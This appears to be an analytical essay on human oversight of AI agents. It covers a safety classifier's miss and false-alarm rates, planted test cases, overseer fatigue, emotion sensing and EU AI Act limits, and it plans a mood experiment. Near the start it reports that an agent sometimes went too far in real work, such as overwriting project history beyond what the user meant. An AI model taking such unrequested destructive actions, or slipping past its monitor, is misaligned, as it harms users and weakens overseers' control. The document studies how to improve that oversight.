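In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone too far in real work, compared with 11% of the commands planted in the experiment. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

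At these rates, screening would deal with both the repetition of prompts and the rarity of harmful actions among them. In the example of 20,000 actions, the software would raise about 80 false alarms and catch 16.6 of the 20 harmful actions. If it asked the overseer about everything it blocked, the overseer would get about one prompt a day instead of 200, and 17% of those prompts would concern harmful actions instead of 0.1%.

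It would also let 3.4 harmful actions run without a prompt, and the overseer could still approve some of the others. In Yan's experiment, people whose prompts had already been through a model approved 46% of the unrequested actions they saw. At that rate, another 7.6 harmful actions would get through, for a total of 11. Asking a person would then be less safe than leaving the blocks in place. Anthropic leaves the block in place for some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants one has to run it by hand or switch to another mode.

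The overseer may still be better placed than the classifier to judge whether the user agreed to an action, because the person who made a request knows what it was meant to cover. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

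### Breaks

A break from warnings helps a little. Vance and colleagues found that students had about 2.2 times the odds of heeding a risky warning after at least a day without any (*e*^0.787). The evidence is borderline (p ≈ .06 on the usual two-sided test). The gain offsets the decline from only about 29 warnings (0.787 ÷ 0.027, the decline per warning), and an overseer who gets 200 prompts a day would see that many before mid-morning.

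Shorter breaks may help more with the vigilance decrement, which develops within a single watch. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, but they didn't test this. A new reviewer would be less used to the agent but would also know less about the project, and might miss different things.

### Planted test cases

Airports already use planted cases. Their software adds a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with students searching for rare letters. In one experiment, the 32 participants found 68.0% of the rare targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, with no significant increase in false alarms.

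The gain appears to come from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone, so the method needs many planted cases. In this experiment, they raised the share of searches with a target from about 20% to 40%, and people still missed almost a quarter of the real targets. An overseer with 200 prompts a day would need about 22 planted ones to bring the share of harmful-looking prompts to 10%. Two a day would bring it to only 1.1%, close to the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets.

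Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including responding more slowly and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

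Planted cases also seem to help only with targets that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters but planted only one, detection of the other didn't improve. An overseer whose test cases are all deletions might get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting an upload of the customer list.

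## Measuring an overseer's state and testing its effect

Planted cases and automatic screening change the overseer's task. An employer could instead look for signs that an overseer is in the wrong state to do it. But available sensors are better at detecting arousal than at distinguishing feelings, and EU law largely forbids employers to use AI for this purpose. Employers also don't know which moods to look for, because nobody seems to have tested which ones impair oversight.

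### Five signals at a desk

| Signal | What it picks up | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Valence and arousal, as the person judges them | Calm with sleepy, and real feelings with the answer an employer wants |
| Heart rate | How activated the body is | Fear, excitement, coffee and a walk upstairs |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, which rises with arousal | Pleasant and unpleasant arousal, or either with a warm room |
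| Facial expression | Movements of the face | Anger with concentration, and happiness with politeness |
| Typing | Speed, rhythm and corrections | Tiredness with a difficult task or a new keyboard |

Asking overseers how they feel is easy, and it is the most direct way to learn whether a feeling is pleasant. But overseers may hide a bad mood if admitting it could lose them a shift, and each question interrupts their work.

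Measuring heart rate and skin conductance doesn't interrupt the overseer, but both respond to the work as well as to mood. An overseer who has just noticed a database disappearing will probably start to sweat, so a sensor might flag them as unfit just when they are doing the job well. Using both sensors doesn't solve this, because the same fright affects both. Typing is limited as a measure because an overseer who mostly reads and clicks "allow" types very little.

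### How much a face reveals

Cameras are attractive because most laptops already have one, but people often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that tested whether six emotions, including happiness, anger and fear, occur with their predicted expressions. In studies that coded full expressions in detail, the average effect size was only .13. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites results from 76 studies with 4,487 people. The predicted expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, so a camera system that relies on the predicted angry face would miss most anger.

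*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, interprets the evidence differently. It calls the association substantial and larger than 76% of the average effects reported in personality and social psychology. Both sides can be right, because the average correlation between expression and emotion across the 76 studies was 0.31. That is respectable for a psychological theory, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation (0.31²), which is too little to justify taking a particular person off a shift.

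The same facial expression can also accompany opposite feelings. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled during both a delightful task and a frustrating one. A camera-based measure might therefore record an overseer as happy when they are smiling in frustration at an agent's repeated failures.

Software that learns from data may infer emotion from faces better than software that looks for textbook expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos and found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt. But individuals differed greatly, and many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries studied, even when the feelings were similar. A threshold set in one country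 could therefore give wrong results in another.

A model that works in one simulator may fail elsewhere. The *EmoTake* and *ViE-Take* prediction models each learned from about two dozen drivers in the same simulator. With so few people, a model can pick up on the lighting, the camera angle or the way eyes follow a cartoon. If the same driver appears in both the training and the test data, the model may just recognise the driver. Testing it on new people prevents that, but they still sit in the same simulator and watch the same clips. An overseer reads text in an office and may keep a blank face for hours.

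*Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* is slightly more hopeful, suggesting that spontaneous reactions in real settings could be more informative than laboratory ones. Someone would have to test this on overseers before anyone relied on it.

### What EU law allows

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

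The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on how to interpret the ban, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

In the Commission's view, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, heartbeats and the way a person types, but not the content of what they write. An employer's software could therefore look for anger in the wording of an overseer's messages to an agent without breaching the ban, but not in the rhythm of their keystrokes. The ban also doesn't cover questionnaires in which overseers rate their own mood, though data protection law still applies to both the questionnaires and the analysis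 of messages.

The Act classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain, so detecting it doesn't count as inferring emotion. It gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, and the same should apply to a tired overseer. But the Commission lists measuring employees' boredom among the things an employer may not normally do. It also says that exam software would fall under the ban if it detected "emotional arousal and anxiousness". So an employer may use a camera to check whether an overseer is falling asleep, but usually not whether the overseer is bored, tense or cheerful.

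In practice, these states are hard to separate. Drooping eyelids, for example, could mean either boredom or fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later post in the same series, criticises this fine distinction and adds that the Act doesn't distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves the status of mood detection unclear. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a smartwatch "mood monitor" as emotion recognition, which suggests that mood counts. These guidelines concern a different part of the Act, but the Commission uses the same definition for both parts.

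The Commission says that the safety exception protects life and health, not property, so it would not let an employer monitor someone who guards a customer database, however expensive a mistake might be. It might cover someone whose agent controls a chemical plant, since the Commission accepts measuring stress or poor concentration where either would pose a specific danger, such as when people work with dangerous chemicals. Even then, the monitoring must be strictly necessary, and the employer may not use the data to judge the person's performance.

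The employer must also ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. When people oversee AI agents, there often is one. If the agent can wait for a second person's approval before opening a valve, the employer will struggle to show that it needs to monitor the first person's heartbeat.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also delays the rules for high-risk systems, including any emotion recognition the exceptions allow, until 2 December 2027. In November 2026, ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* still described this amendment as the first major revision of how the Act takes effect, and the ban does not appear to have changed since, as of early December.

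Data protection law can also stop such monitoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could induce moods instead of inferring them, by randomly assigning participants to film clips that are pleasant or unpleasant and exciting or calming, which gives four groups. A fifth group with neutral clips would show whether a good mood helps or a bad one harms. Participants would rate their valence and arousal straight after the clip, before anything had gone wrong, and the researchers would compare them by the clip they saw. Because induced moods fade, participants would watch a second clip halfway through.

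Each participant would then supervise an agent tidying up a small company's orders on a copy of a real server. The agent would take 200 actions. It would stop and ask for a decision on half of them, and carry out the other half unless the participant stepped in. One action in each half would be harmful, such as deleting the only copy of last month's orders. Participants would lose part of their payment for any damage, so they would have something at stake, although less than a real overseer has.

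The researchers would need four separate scores:

- **Detection** is the share of harmful actions that people stop.
- **Needless stops** are the share of harmless actions that people stop. Together with detection, they give each group's sensitivity and criterion. Two harmful actions are too few to calculate these for one person.
- **Delay** is the time from the first visible sign of harm to the stop. People who never stop the agent have no delay, but survival analysis, a method from medical research, can include them as people who had not yet acted when time ran out.
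- **Repair** is the share of the damage that people find and undo. Everyone should get the same damaged server for this part, whether or not they stopped the agent, because otherwise the slowest people would have the most to repair.

Separating requested from unrequested takeovers matters because mood might affect only one of them. A cheerful overseer could answer the agent's questions well but stop watching the log when the agent isn't asking any.

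The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. If each person does the task in two moods on different days, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% level is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the average difference between the two moods, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For *d* = 0.3, the formula gives 87, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 90. This design suits delay and repair. With only 31 people, the same comparison would detect an effect of that size about 37% of the time.

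Detection needs separate groups, because people who have found one planted error will probably look harder for the next. To compare catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ when each person sees one harmful action, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 50% and 60%, this gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388.

| Effect to detect | People needed |
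|---|---|
| A difference of 0.3 standard deviations within the same person | About 90 |
| A catch rate of 60% instead of 50%, with one harmful action each | About 390 per group, 780 in all |
| The same, with two harmful actions each | About 235 per group, 470 in all |
| A mood effect 10 points larger in excited people than in calm ones | About 770 in each of four groups, 3,100 in all |

The third row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between a person's two results. If the researchers analyse requested and unrequested takeovers separately, they again have only one harmful action per person and need 780 people. These totals exclude the neutral group.

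The second row is feasible, since Anthropic has already shown 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each. The last row is much harder to achieve, and the 2020 driving experiment tested for that kind of difference with only 31 people.

### Managing moods or changing the task

Suppose the experiment found that severe stress lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50%, and that overseers are severely stressed in 5% of their shifts. The overall catch rate would be 59.5%. An employer who detected every stressed overseer and replaced each with a calm one would raise it to 60%.

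Real detectors also make mistakes. The best stress model in Liu's thesis was right 88% of the time. If a detector were that accurate for both stressed and unstressed overseers, and overseers were stressed in 50 of 1,000 shifts, it would correctly flag 44 of those 50 shifts and wrongly flag 114 of the other 950. So 114 of its 158 alarms, or about 72%, would be false.

A false alarm about a person does more harm than a false alarm about a command. The employer may send home someone who was fit to work and bring in a colleague who doesn't know what the agent has been doing. Repeated alarms could damage the person's career, and heart data may reveal an illness they had kept private. Monitoring may even cause the problem it is meant to detect, since the Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work.

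Changing the task helps overseers in any mood, and the employer doesn't have to know what mood each one is in. By the end of Vance and colleagues' experiment with app warnings, people who saw varied designs refused 21 percentage points more of the risky apps than people who saw a constant design. That is about 40 times the half-point gain from perfect stress detection, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. If overseers were severely stressed in half their shifts, perfect detection would gain five points, but the employer should probably examine the job before buying sensors.

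Sleepiness is the best candidate for monitoring, because its effects on drivers are large and EU law doesn't treat detecting it as inferring emotion. For other states, employers could let overseers judge their own state and postpone an irreversible approval, or pass it to a colleague, without giving a reason. Some overseers will misjudge their state, but a mistake would usually cause only a short delay.
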